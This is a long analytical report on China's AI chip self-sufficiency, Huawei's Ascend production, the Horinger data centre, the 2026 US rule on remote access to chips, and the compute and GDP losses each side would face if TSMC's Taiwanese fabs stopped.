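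DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, or about 13% of the world total. That share is much higher than Epoch AI's 4%, mainly because DIGITIMES counts a 950PR and a B300 as one chip each.

The smaller designers can't add much to the number of AI chips China makes from its own parts, because they compete with Huawei for the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028. Foreign foundries have also made some of the smaller designers' chips, so a chip sold by a Chinese company may contain a die made abroad.

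### Horinger and DeepSeek

Production figures mean more if the chips are being used in working data centres. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images bought by Epoch AI to estimate how much heat the rooftop cooling units could remove, which limits how much power the chips inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Three of them appeared to be running, based on signs that included moving fans and a plume of water vapour.

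Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's chip sales over time to work out which chips each building would have received. They estimate that Horinger has about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

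The Horinger data centre is good evidence that Huawei can install Ascend chips by the hundred thousand. It is weaker evidence for the production estimates, because the satellite images show cooling equipment rather than chips, and Epoch AI estimated the chips inside from its own sales figures. It is weaker still as evidence of self-sufficiency, because a teardown of the 910C found a TSMC die and Korean memory, so much of China's showcase data centre probably came from Taiwan and South Korea. The next building at the site should be different. In *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950s, which would help bring the campus to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

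Ascend chips are already useful for running trained models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 with Ascend support from the first day, and orders for the 950PR followed within days, according to a reader's comment on ChinaTalk that cites Reuters. In December, DeepSeek said Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). A year earlier, SemiAnalysis found that most of DeepSeek's output still came from Western hardware.

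Training a new model is harder, since thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends and couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia's chips. Part of the trouble is Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek's researchers also found that the 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100, compared with nearly 80% on paper.

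There have been signs of progress since then. The food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If they were all 910Cs, that would be about 40,000 H100-equivalents, or half of Horinger's total. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs.

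Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's current racks link 72. This makes larger jobs possible, but chip supply still limits how many SuperPoDs Huawei can build. The 320,000 950DTs in the 2026 estimate would fill only 39.

### Continuing, meeting demand and matching rivals

People who disagree about whether China is self-sufficient in AI chips often use different standards. The easiest standard to meet is whether China could keep making AI chips if foreign chips and parts stopped arriving, and it probably could. The 950PR and the 950DTs with Chinese HBM provide about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, or 380,000 if Downing is right that the Chinese HBM isn't ready yet. Either would be a large cut from 880,000, but not a collapse. Both figures assume that SMIC and CXMT can keep their foreign machines running and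 get photoresist.

China is not self-sufficient if that means making enough chips to meet its own demand. Huawei admitted in September that supply couldn't keep up (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smuggled Nvidia chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. Yet inventories at three of the smaller Chinese designers grew sharply in the first half of 2026 (Caixin Global, *China's AI chipmakers are turning self-reliance into sales*, 2026), though some of that stock could be processors waiting for memory. IDC expects Chinese spending on AI servers to quadruple between 2025 and 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei's output grows 14- to 20-fold from 2026 to 2030, so China might come close to meeting demand by then.

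Matching American rivals is the hardest standard, and China has almost no chance of meeting it by 2030. Even in that optimistic scenario, Huawei's output would be well below what Nvidia is likely to reach two years earlier.

For the next few years, China will probably be able to keep making AI chips without foreign parts, but not enough to meet its demand or match its rivals. This is the worst combination for Taiwan. China's loss if TSMC's fabs stop (L) falls, while its unmet demand keeps the value of capturing them (V) high, and its gap with American developers keeps its interest in slowing them down (r) high.

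## How much computing power would each side's AI developers lose if TSMC's Taiwanese fabs stopped?

American AI developers would lose nearly all their new chips. Nvidia alone will make about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Google, Amazon and AMD also rely on TSMC for their AI processors. Chinese developers would lose much less, but their loss would be larger than Huawei's progress suggests because they also use TSMC-made Nvidia chips, which they buy, smuggle or rent abroad. Both sides would keep the chips they already have. The American installed base is roughly 41 million H100-equivalents, and China would need more than four years to match it even if Huawei doubled its output every year.

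### What the West could make without Taiwan

Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026. If other designers get about as much computing power from each gigabyte of HBM, the world's AI chips for the year total about 44 million H100-equivalents. This crude estimate suggests that the total loss would be about twice Nvidia's output. Many new data centres would also stand empty. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year.

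TSMC makes some AI processors in Arizona, but Stratechery noted in January 2026 that they still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC's own packaging plant in Arizona is still under construction, so losing the Taiwanese plants would leave most American-made dies unusable.

Packaging would probably be a tighter limit than wafers. Most of the 5.9 million chips that Nvidia will make in 2026 contain two dies of nearly the largest printable size. If TSMC gets 45 good dies from each wafer, Nvidia needs about 260,000 wafers a year, or 22,000 a month. When TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, it planned to make 20,000 wafers a month there. At that rate, the fab could nearly meet Nvidia's needs, but only if Apple and every other customer gave up their share. Nvidia would also have to stay with its older 4 nm-class designs, because its new Rubin chips need a 3 nm process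 that TSMC has so far run only in Taiwan.

Some packaging capacity exists outside Taiwan. Intel has advanced packaging lines in New Mexico, and the American company Amkor has plants in South Korea. It is very uncertain how many Nvidia-sized packages they could make in an emergency, but even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than two and a half times what Huawei will make this year. For the next few years, a packaging plant outside Taiwan would therefore probably protect American AI developers more than another fab would.

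Samsung and Intel could make processors too, but not Nvidia's current ones. A chip's layout works only on the process its engineers designed it for, and getting the chip to work on a new one takes years, according to Stratechery. Few large customers have made the effort, because TSMC's process and service have been better and they could lose a whole product generation if a chip failed. Tesla is an exception, having agreed in 2025 to have Samsung make a future AI chip in Texas. An emergency would immediately make customers willing to switch, but engineers would still have to redo and test the designs.

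New fabs would take at least as long. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that building one takes two to three years. TSMC planned to invest $52–56 billion in 2026, and Wei expected this to add almost nothing to output that year, a little in 2027 and much more in 2028 and 2029. TSMC had all its engineers and a working supply chain when he made that forecast. After a war in Taiwan, three years would be a good result, and four or five seems more likely.

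### Nvidia chips in China and abroad

Chinese developers have relied on American-designed chips for most of the history of modern AI. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examined 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% were trained on Western hardware. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, mostly the slowed-down H800 and H20.

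Legal sales now depend on licences. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers (Carbonaro, 2026, *Jensen Huang’s defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair*). The Institute for Progress warned in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that this would give China better chips than any its own companies could make. The Chinese government has discouraged purchases, so legal imports are probably well below what the licences allow.

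Smuggling is harder to measure. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities and through Southeast Asia. It also examines who owns a $4.6 billion chip importer that American officials were already investigating. Smuggling depends on TSMC as much as legal sales do, since every smuggled Nvidia processor comes from the legal supply.

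Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them. Many train their models in foreign data centres and run the finished models at home, according to Caijing's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026). Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, had less than 400 megawatts of contracted data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and now has over 2,300. That is about eight times the AI capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, though Chinese companies rent only part of it. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand.

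The best overall estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The South China Morning Post reported its figures in October 2026, and ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) summarised them:

| Computing power available to China (H100-equivalents) | October 2026 | End of 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million | 2.8 million |
| Installed in China | 3.6 million | 6.0 million |
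| Total | 4.6 million | 8.8 million |

The middle row is the total minus the rented capacity. The institute expected about 65% of the 2027 total to come from American-designed chips, which implies that Chinese-designed chips would provide about 3 million H100-equivalents.

TSMC's share of the growth in Chinese developers' computing power is larger still. Chinese companies will make chips equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s in 2026. If they make the same amount in 2027 because their stock of Korean memory has run out, the remaining 3.1 million of the forecast growth of 4.2 million has to come from foreign chips. TSMC would then supply nearly three-quarters of the growth.

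### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until 19 November, renting was mostly legal because American export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their remote use. The rule that took effect that day is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing controls by renting in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security.

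According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced AI chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. Exporters need separate licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has an American parent.

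The limit for "significant" computing power is very low, at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 counts for roughly 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, or around 220 of Nvidia's B300s, which fill three racks. To rent 1 million H100-equivalents without licences, Chinese companies would have to spread them over some 1,300 data centres, which couldn't share work because the rule counts linked data centres as a single site.

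The rule had not yet had its full effect by early December. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Enforcement also depends on exporters knowing who the real customer is, and a Chinese company can use a foreign shell company to conceal its identity. The rule makes the forecast of 2.8 million rented H100-equivalents out of date, but an estimate of zero would be too low.

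The threat to withhold future chips puts strong pressure on a Malaysian operator that wants to expand. If TSMC's fabs stopped, there would be few new chips to withhold, and the operator might prefer to keep its Chinese customers. The United States could still prosecute or sanction the operator.

### What the scrutiny of Nvidia changed

In early November, Nvidia said it was investigating whether Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to PBS News' *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy* (2026), Huang had told the board about a relationship with a business executive. The New York Times had reported that American intelligence believed the business executive was gathering information for Beijing. China's foreign ministry called that report unsubstantiated.

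The executive worked for Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company that the Commerce Department had been investigating over chip smuggling. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026), Nvidia's general counsel called a senior Commerce official about the case in 2025, and the official's staff then faced limits on what they could investigate.

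The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity as spy scandal* (2026) reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were contacting foreign data centres to reserve Nvidia chips because they expected Washington to restrict such rentals. The Commerce Department announced the rule three days later.

The scandal probably affected the timing of the rule more than its existence. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access by 369 to 22 in January. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), Commerce had been reviewing the rentals since the summer, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them. But Morrison Foerster mentions the attention to smuggling and the prospect of tough questions from Congress as background to the rule.

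According to the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in *Jensen Huang’s Denials About Nvidia Chip Smuggling Come Back to Haunt Him* (Serrano, 2026), Huang had said there was "no evidence" of smuggling but acknowledged under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had reached China this way. *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he made a similar concession two days later. The admissions make stricter enforcement more likely, but there is no evidence yet that fewer chips are getting through.

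Computing power was already scarce in China. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November DeepSeek capped daily use by non-paying users and cut off their long conversations. It is too early to blame the new rule for these limits, since data centres have until February to comply.

### The first year of a stoppage

American developers' existing chips would protect them well at first. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's. China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, so the United States would have about 41 million. That estimate is rough, and the true figure could be much higher. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in computing power for training at 16 to 1, which would imply a larger total if the same ratio held for all AI computing power.

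Suppose that TSMC's Taiwanese fabs and packaging plants stop at the start of 2027 and the West has no replacement that year. To estimate what the United States would lose, assume that Nvidia's output would otherwise have grown at a steady rate from 23 million in 2026 to about 100 million in 2028. That gives 48 million for 2027. As of May 2025, almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States. If about the same share of the new chips went there, the United States would have added 36 million. The result at the end of 2027 is:

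| | TSMC running | TSMC stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 77 million | 41 million | 47% |
| China, if renting continues as forecast | 8.8 million | 5.7 million | 35% |
| China, if the November rule ends renting | 6.0 million | 4.7 million | 22% |

The United States would lose more than ten times as much computing power as China, but before the November rule the two countries' percentage losses were fairly close. If the rule works, China's loss falls from 35% to 22%. Like the earlier export controls, the rule would therefore reduce what China stands to lose in a war over Taiwan (L).

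These figures are sensitive to China's own production. If that production doubled in 2027 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents and the forecast totals stayed the same, foreign chips would account for less of the growth. China's losses would then be 23% with renting and 3% without it.

The American lead in computing power would shrink little in the first year. With renting, it would fall from about 9 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Without renting, it would be 9 to 1 at the end of 2027, instead of the nearly 13 to 1 it would otherwise have reached. China would avoid falling further behind, which its leaders might value, but it would not catch up.

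This counts only the effect of losing the fabs. If a Chinese attack stopped them, Washington would surely also try to cut off China's access to the million H100-equivalents it already rents. In the earlier model, that loss falls under the other costs of war (W).

A short blockade would have a smaller effect. If undamaged fabs stopped for the first six months of 2027, Nvidia would lose about 24 million H100-equivalents of output, more than its total for 2026. Huawei would make perhaps 900,000 in that time if it was on course to double its output. Once materials and power returned, Nvidia would match Huawei's six-month output in about two weeks at its pre-blockade rate, though restarting the production lines could add months of delay.

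### How long would China need to catch up?

A longer stoppage gives Huawei time to grow. If its output is multiplied by r each year, the computing power it adds in the n years after 2026 is

0.88 × (r + r² + … + rⁿ) million H100-equivalents

If Huawei's output doubles each year (r = 2), it makes 1.8 million in 2027, 3.5 million in 2028, 7.0 million in 2029 and 14.1 million in 2030. Its cumulative output from 2027 onward is 12.3 million by the end of 2029 and 26.4 million by the end of 2030. That total passes Nvidia's output for 2026 alone, 23 million, only in the autumn of 2030.

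Doubling every year is an optimistic assumption. Huawei would have to multiply its output by 1.9 to 2.1 each year to reach even the 12–18 million in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030.

The comparison with one year of Nvidia's output also makes the task look easier than it is. To match the United States, China would have to reach the whole American installed base of 41 million, starting from the 3.6 million that it has at home. The next table gives both dates for several assumptions:

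| Huawei's output after 2026 | Passes Nvidia's 2026 output | China passes the American installed base |
|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | Mid-2029 | Early 2030 |
| Doubles each year | Autumn 2030 | Spring 2031 |
| Doubles each year, without Korean memory | Mid-2031 | Early 2032 |
| Grows by half each year | Mid-2032 | 2033 |
| Halves each year | Never | Never |

The third row starts from 500,000 H100-equivalents, the part of Huawei's 2026 output that uses Chinese memory. The table leaves out other Chinese designers, whose combined output is about a quarter of Huawei's. Including them would bring the doubling date forward by a few months, but correcting for the Ascend's weaker performance in practice would move it back by about as much.

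A war could easily cause the halving. If the war that stopped TSMC also cut SMIC off from imported photoresist and ASML's spare parts, Huawei might never add even another 900,000 H100-equivalents. The doubling is much more plausible if an earthquake closes TSMC's fabs, since foreign suppliers would then have no new reason to cut China off.

### What could reverse the result

China would overtake the United States only if the stoppage lasted long enough. If the West needed three years to replace Taiwan's output, Huawei would have to multiply its own output by 3.1 every year to pass 41 million in that time. Four years would require an annual factor of 2.2, just above Epoch AI's most optimistic range. Five years would require 1.8, which the optimistic Chinese scenario would meet.

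Even a small Western supply would delay that. If Arizona, Samsung, Intel and the packaging plants outside Taiwan could together provide 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, China would overtake in the autumn of 2031 instead of the spring. Twice that supply would delay it until early 2032. If the American base were larger, at 74 million H100-equivalents, or 16 times China's total, China would overtake about a year later.

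AI chips run hot, and some fail every year. These failures would help China catch up, because American developers have far more old chips and could not replace them. If both sides lost 10% of their chips annually, the American stock would shrink to about 27 million by the end of 2030. China would draw level then if it had been doubling its output, a few months sooner than if no chips failed. If both sides lost 20% annually, China would draw level in the middle of 2030. American companies could slow the decline by running chips less hard or taking parts from broken servers.

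Korean memory could make a bigger difference. Samsung and SK Hynix would still be making HBM, but Nvidia, their largest customer, would have almost no processors to pair with it. Prices would probably collapse, and smugglers could try to buy some of the surplus. Nvidia uses 73 times as much HBM as China can supply to Huawei in 2026, so a tenth of Nvidia's supply would be enough for about 880,000 H100-equivalents, which would double Huawei's output for the year.

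Even with unlimited memory, Huawei would soon be limited by the number of dies SMIC could make. If SMIC's current advanced lines made only Ascend 950 dies, they could produce between 7 million and 35 million good ones a year, enough for about 1.8 million to 8.7 million H100-equivalents. Huawei therefore could not match Nvidia's 2026 output within a year, but it could triple its own output once or twice, which would bring the overtaking date much closer. South Korea's government would therefore have considerable influence over who gained from the loss of TSMC, and the United States would press it hard to keep the memory out of China.

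A reversal could come earlier for the largest AI projects. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States can't. If five American developers split the 41 million H100-equivalents equally, each would have about 8 million. If Huawei doubled its output every year, China would have nearly 9 million at home by the end of 2028. A single national project could then have more computing power than any one American company, but only if Chinese companies stopped using their chips for everything else. The US government could respond by pooling American chips too.

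A large advantage in computing power has also produced only a small lead in AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, despite the 16-to-1 gap in training compute. It attributes this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that American chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months. If Chinese developers learn this much from American models, slowing American AI would also slow Chinese AI, because there would be fewer new models to learn from.

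## Would chip self-sufficiency protect China's wider economy?

Domestic AI chips would protect very little of China's wider economy. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a year-long blockade of Taiwan would cost China 8.9% of its GDP, largely because Taiwanese chips of every kind would stop arriving. AI chips are a small part of that loss. If all 1.5 million Ascend chips that Huawei will make in 2026 sold for $37,000 each, the recent price of its 950DT card, they would be worth about $55 billion, or 0.3% of China's GDP. Making older chips and phone processors at home would help much more, but China would still lose foreign customers, shipping and investment.

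### What the models estimate

Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the financial news company, modelled five scenarios for the Taiwan Strait, from war to reconciliation. In the war scenario, China invades, the United States intervenes, the fighting stays in the Asia-Pacific, and nobody uses nuclear weapons. In the blockade scenario, Taiwan can't export chips or import the materials to make them. Both last a year so that the results are comparable, although the economists expect a real blockade would end much sooner.

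The economists start with the chip shortage. By their figures, Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. The first figure is well below the 90% usually quoted. They assume that factories cut output in line with the shortage, since a car missing one chip can't be finished. In a blockade, production of phones and other advanced electronics therefore falls by 60%, and that of cars and home electronics by 30%. They use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate how the losses spread to suppliers such as metal producers. They then add a trade shock, using tariffs to stand in for sanctions, and a financial shock.

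A gloomier estimate comes from a study that the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, commissioned from McKinsey after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. McKinsey estimated that if Taiwan's chips stopped coming, China would lose $2.8 trillion and the United States $2.5 trillion. The study stayed confidential until the New York Times revealed its results in February 2026, in Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. The industry was seeking $50 billion in subsidies at the time of the study, so it had an interest in large numbers, but it probably wouldn't have kept the study secret if it was meant for lobbying.

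Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* (2022) adds up the business that a blockade would put at risk in a year: $1.6 trillion in revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips, $565 billion of Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion of China's trade that would lose its bank financing. These are sales and trade flows, so they can't be compared directly with GDP. Rhodium left out sanctions, military escalation and knock-on effects, and calls its total a minimum.

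| Estimate | Scenario | China | United States | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics | War, first year | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade, first year | −8.9% | −3.2% | −5.3% |
| McKinsey, reported by Mickle | No Taiwanese chips | −16% | −11% | About $10 trillion of GDP depends on Taiwan |
| Rhodium Group | Blockade | No separate total | No separate total | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk |

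China's loss is larger than America's in every row that gives both. McKinsey's estimate is the most striking because it counts only the missing chips, yet it shows a larger loss for China than Bloomberg's estimate for an entire war. The reason is hard to determine without McKinsey's method.

In Bloomberg's war scenario, unlike in its blockade scenario, China stops exporting its own chips, which removes 32% of the world's capacity for older chips. Output outside China then falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other industries that use chips, while Chinese factories face a shortfall of only 30%. America's loss is twice as large in the war as in the blockade, but China's is only about a quarter larger. China's chip industry therefore already gives it some protection and a way to hurt other countries, mainly through chips unrelated to AI.

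Bloomberg's 2024 edition, reprinted in The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*, put China's loss in a war at 16.7%. The two editions make different assumptions about sanctions and supply, so the improvement can't simply be credited to SMIC. The estimate for a blockade has hardly changed.

### How much of China's loss comes from missing chips?

Of the 23% of GDP that Bloomberg estimates South Korea would lose in a war, 15.5 percentage points come from chips, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance, according to The Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%*. China's loss in a blockade can be split roughly using Bloomberg's milder scenario of rising tension. In that scenario, the United States and China put 25% tariffs on each other, China and America's allies add 5% tariffs, and China loses 0.6% of GDP. The blockade scenario doubles the US-China tariffs and multiplies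 those between China and America's allies by five. If losses grow in proportion, trade costs China between 1.2 and 3 points. Finance might cost another 0.6, if China is about as sensitive as South Korea and the loss shrinks in line with the smaller financial shock. Missing chips would then account for the remaining 5 to 7 of the 8.9 points China loses in a blockade.

In Bloomberg's model, even complete self-sufficiency wouldn't save all of this, because the model counts only the larger of the chip and trade shocks in each industry. For example, if missing chips would cut an industry's output by 30% and lost customers would cut it by 20%, the model records a loss of 30%. If China then made every chip the industry needed, the industry would still lose 20% of its output because of the lost customers.

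The benefit also depends on which chips China makes. Taiwan makes much more than AI processors. *Silicon Island*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites UMC, a large foundry for older chips used in cars and telecoms, and three Taiwanese memory makers. China could replace many of these products fairly soon, since its fabs are strongest in older chips.

Phone production would be harder to protect. Bloomberg expects Huawei to be partly insulated because it has its own supply chain, but Xiaomi, Vivo, Oppo and Honor buy processors from Qualcomm and MediaTek, which use TSMC. Those four companies sell roughly 400 million phones a year. If each phone needed a die the size of Huawei's Kirin 9020 and 70% of the dies worked, a wafer would supply about 320 phones, and the four companies would need about 100,000 advanced wafers a month. Estimates of China's current capacity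 range from 20,000 to 60,000, and Huawei wants the same production lines for its Ascend AI chips. Cheaper phones can use smaller dies, so 100,000 is probably too high, but in a blockade Beijing would still have to choose between phone chips and AI chips.

Some Chinese factories couldn't switch to Chinese chips. Most iPhones are assembled in China, and Bloomberg estimates that Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales in a war. However good SMIC became, it couldn't make Apple's processor without Apple's design and years of work to adapt it, so the assembly plants would stand idle. These plants are among the foreign-invested companies that account for 27% of China's exports.

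### Customers, sanctions and capital

Chinese exports are worth about 20% of GDP, compared with 10% for the United States, and support about 13% of Chinese jobs. Logan Wright and Charlie Vest, two Rhodium researchers, give these figures in a chapter of Glaser, Greitens and colleagues' *If China Attacks Taiwan* (2025). They describe a dilemma for Beijing, which wants its industry to need fewer foreign inputs even as the collapse of the property market and weak consumer spending have made growth more dependent on foreign buyers. Chip self-sufficiency reduces the need for foreign inputs but not the dependence on foreign buyers, which grows if new Chinese fabs sell much of their output abroad.

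A CSIS report summarised in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026) found that $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade passes through the strait, including a third of all China's imports. Most of that trade could take another route. Wright and Vest calculate that sailing east of Taiwan adds only a little to fuel costs, and that the mainland ports along the strait handle about 5% of China's seaborne cargo. The $1.3 trillion is therefore a poor guide to what a limited blockade would cost. It would be more relevant in a war with the United States, because the waters east of Taiwan would be a battlefield too. The goods at risk include oil, coal and ores, and making its own chips would not help China replace them.

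Sanctions are the least predictable part. Full sanctions by the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies, could cost the world economy $3 trillion, according to a study by Rhodium and the Atlantic Council that Magnier reported in the South China Morning Post in 2023. About 100 million Chinese jobs depend on foreign demand, 45 million of them on demand from the G7, according to Radio Free Asia's *Taiwan crisis would risk hundreds of billions in G7 exports*. But the G7 countries would have to agree to the sanctions and accept heavy losses of their own. Wright and Vest doubt that they could do so quickly, and expect the effects to come long after a blockaded Taiwan without outside help had given in.

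Making chips at home protects China from a ban on selling it chips, much of which the United States has already imposed, but not from a freeze on its foreign reserves or a ban on Chinese cars.

Investors would react before any government did. CSIS ran private exercises in which hedge funds, pension funds, banks and multinational companies acted out their responses to a Taiwan crisis. According to CSIS's *Scared Strait*, the market reaction to a war, or even an imminent one, would far exceed the effect of financial sanctions, at least in the near term. As a modest precedent, foreign investment in Chinese shares and bonds went from a net inflow of $51 billion a year to an outflow of $289 billion after Russia invaded Ukraine and American interest rates rose, even though the fighting was far from China. Wright and Vest think tens of billions could leave each week during the intense periods of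 even a minor conflict. China's central bank could probably cope with that, but in a major war the currency would fall much further, and imported food and energy would cost more just as export earnings collapsed.

In the earlier model, the cost of missing chips is part of L, the cost to China if Taiwan's fabs stop. Lost customers, sanctions and capital flight are mostly part of W, the other costs of war, and SMIC's progress barely changes them. Whether costs of this size would restrain China's leaders is a separate question.

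### Importing and exporting chips at the same time

China imported $182 billion of chips in the first four months of 2026, more than any other category of goods, according to Andaman Partners' *China's Imports Hit Record Levels in Early 2026* (2026). That is about $45 billion a month, up from the $32 billion a month that The Star's *Chip war* (2024) reports for the first eleven months of 2024. Chip exports have grown faster. Ma reports that they reached $216 billion in January to July 2026, already more than in all of 2025. That is $31 billion a month, so China is still a net importer, but exports offset much of the import bill.

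Denny Roy estimates that Taiwan supplies about a third of China's chips. If it supplies the same share of these imports, China buys about $15 billion of Taiwanese chips a month, or $180 billion a year. That may be somewhat high for 2026, because higher prices for memory chips, many of them Korean, have pushed up the import total.

China's large chip exports don't show that it could manage without chip imports, partly because the same chip can be counted in both. China had 134 plants for assembling, testing and packaging chips in 2021, 27% of the world's total, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025). Suppose a Taiwanese die worth $70 goes to one of these plants and leaves as a finished chip worth $100. Customs officials record a $100 export, and China would lose all of it if the die stopped coming, even though China added only $30 of the value.

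A surplus of memory or power-management chips also doesn't help a phone maker that lacks a processor. Most imported chips are cheap. China imported 501 billion chips in those eleven months of 2024, at an average of 70 cents each. An Ascend worth tens of thousands of dollars replaces very few of the chips that Chinese factories use.

### If Taiwan and South Korea both stopped making chips

Semiconductor analyst Claus Aasholm (2024) suggests in *What if China doesn't want TSMC's factories* that destroying Taiwan's chip industry could be a benefit of a war for China rather than a cost, and asks whether China might base a plan for reunification on doing so. He adds that he is no expert in geopolitics and has no indication that this is about to happen. According to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China might want to destroy TSMC*, South Korea has 28% of the world's chip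 capacity, Taiwan 22% and China 12%, and China's share would rise to about a third without South Korea and Taiwan.

If the world lost 50% of its chipmaking capacity and China lost none, China's share would rise from 12% to 24%, making it the largest producer. But its fabs would make no more chips than before. *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from about 2023, put the country's chip self-sufficiency at around 16%. Even if that figure has since doubled, China could lead the world in chipmaking and still lack most of the chips its factories need. It would also have lost South Korean memory chips, which Huawei's best AI chips still partly depend on.

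Aasholm's scenario depends on South Korea's fabs stopping too, but they might survive a war over Taiwan. Bloomberg estimates severe economic damage to South Korea, but mostly from the loss of Taiwanese chips, and it doesn't assume that factories are bombed. The scenario also assumes that Chinese fabs would still receive foreign photoresist and spare parts, and that other countries would keep buying Chinese electronics after China had impoverished them.

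A sounder argument is that, in a world short of chips, whoever still has some can charge high prices for them or withhold them. Bloomberg's war scenario gives China this power over older chips, which is a large part of why America's loss doubles.

### Which side loses more?

China would lose a larger share of its GDP than the United States, even though the United States would lose far more AI computing power. China's percentage loss of GDP would be nearly three times as large in a blockade and about 1.7 times as large in a war.

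The gap between American and Chinese losses is narrower in dollars than as a share of GDP. With American GDP at about $31 trillion and Chinese GDP at about $20 trillion, Bloomberg's blockade scenario would cost the United States $1.0 trillion and China $1.8 trillion, and its war scenario would cost them $2.0 trillion and $2.2 trillion. Among America's allies, a war would cost the European Union 10.9% of GDP, Japan 14.7% and South Korea 23%. Together with Britain and the United States, they would lose about $5.5 trillion. That is two and a half times China's loss in dollars, but about 9% of their combined GDP, compared with 11% for China. A Chinese leader who cared about relative power could take a little comfort from those figures.

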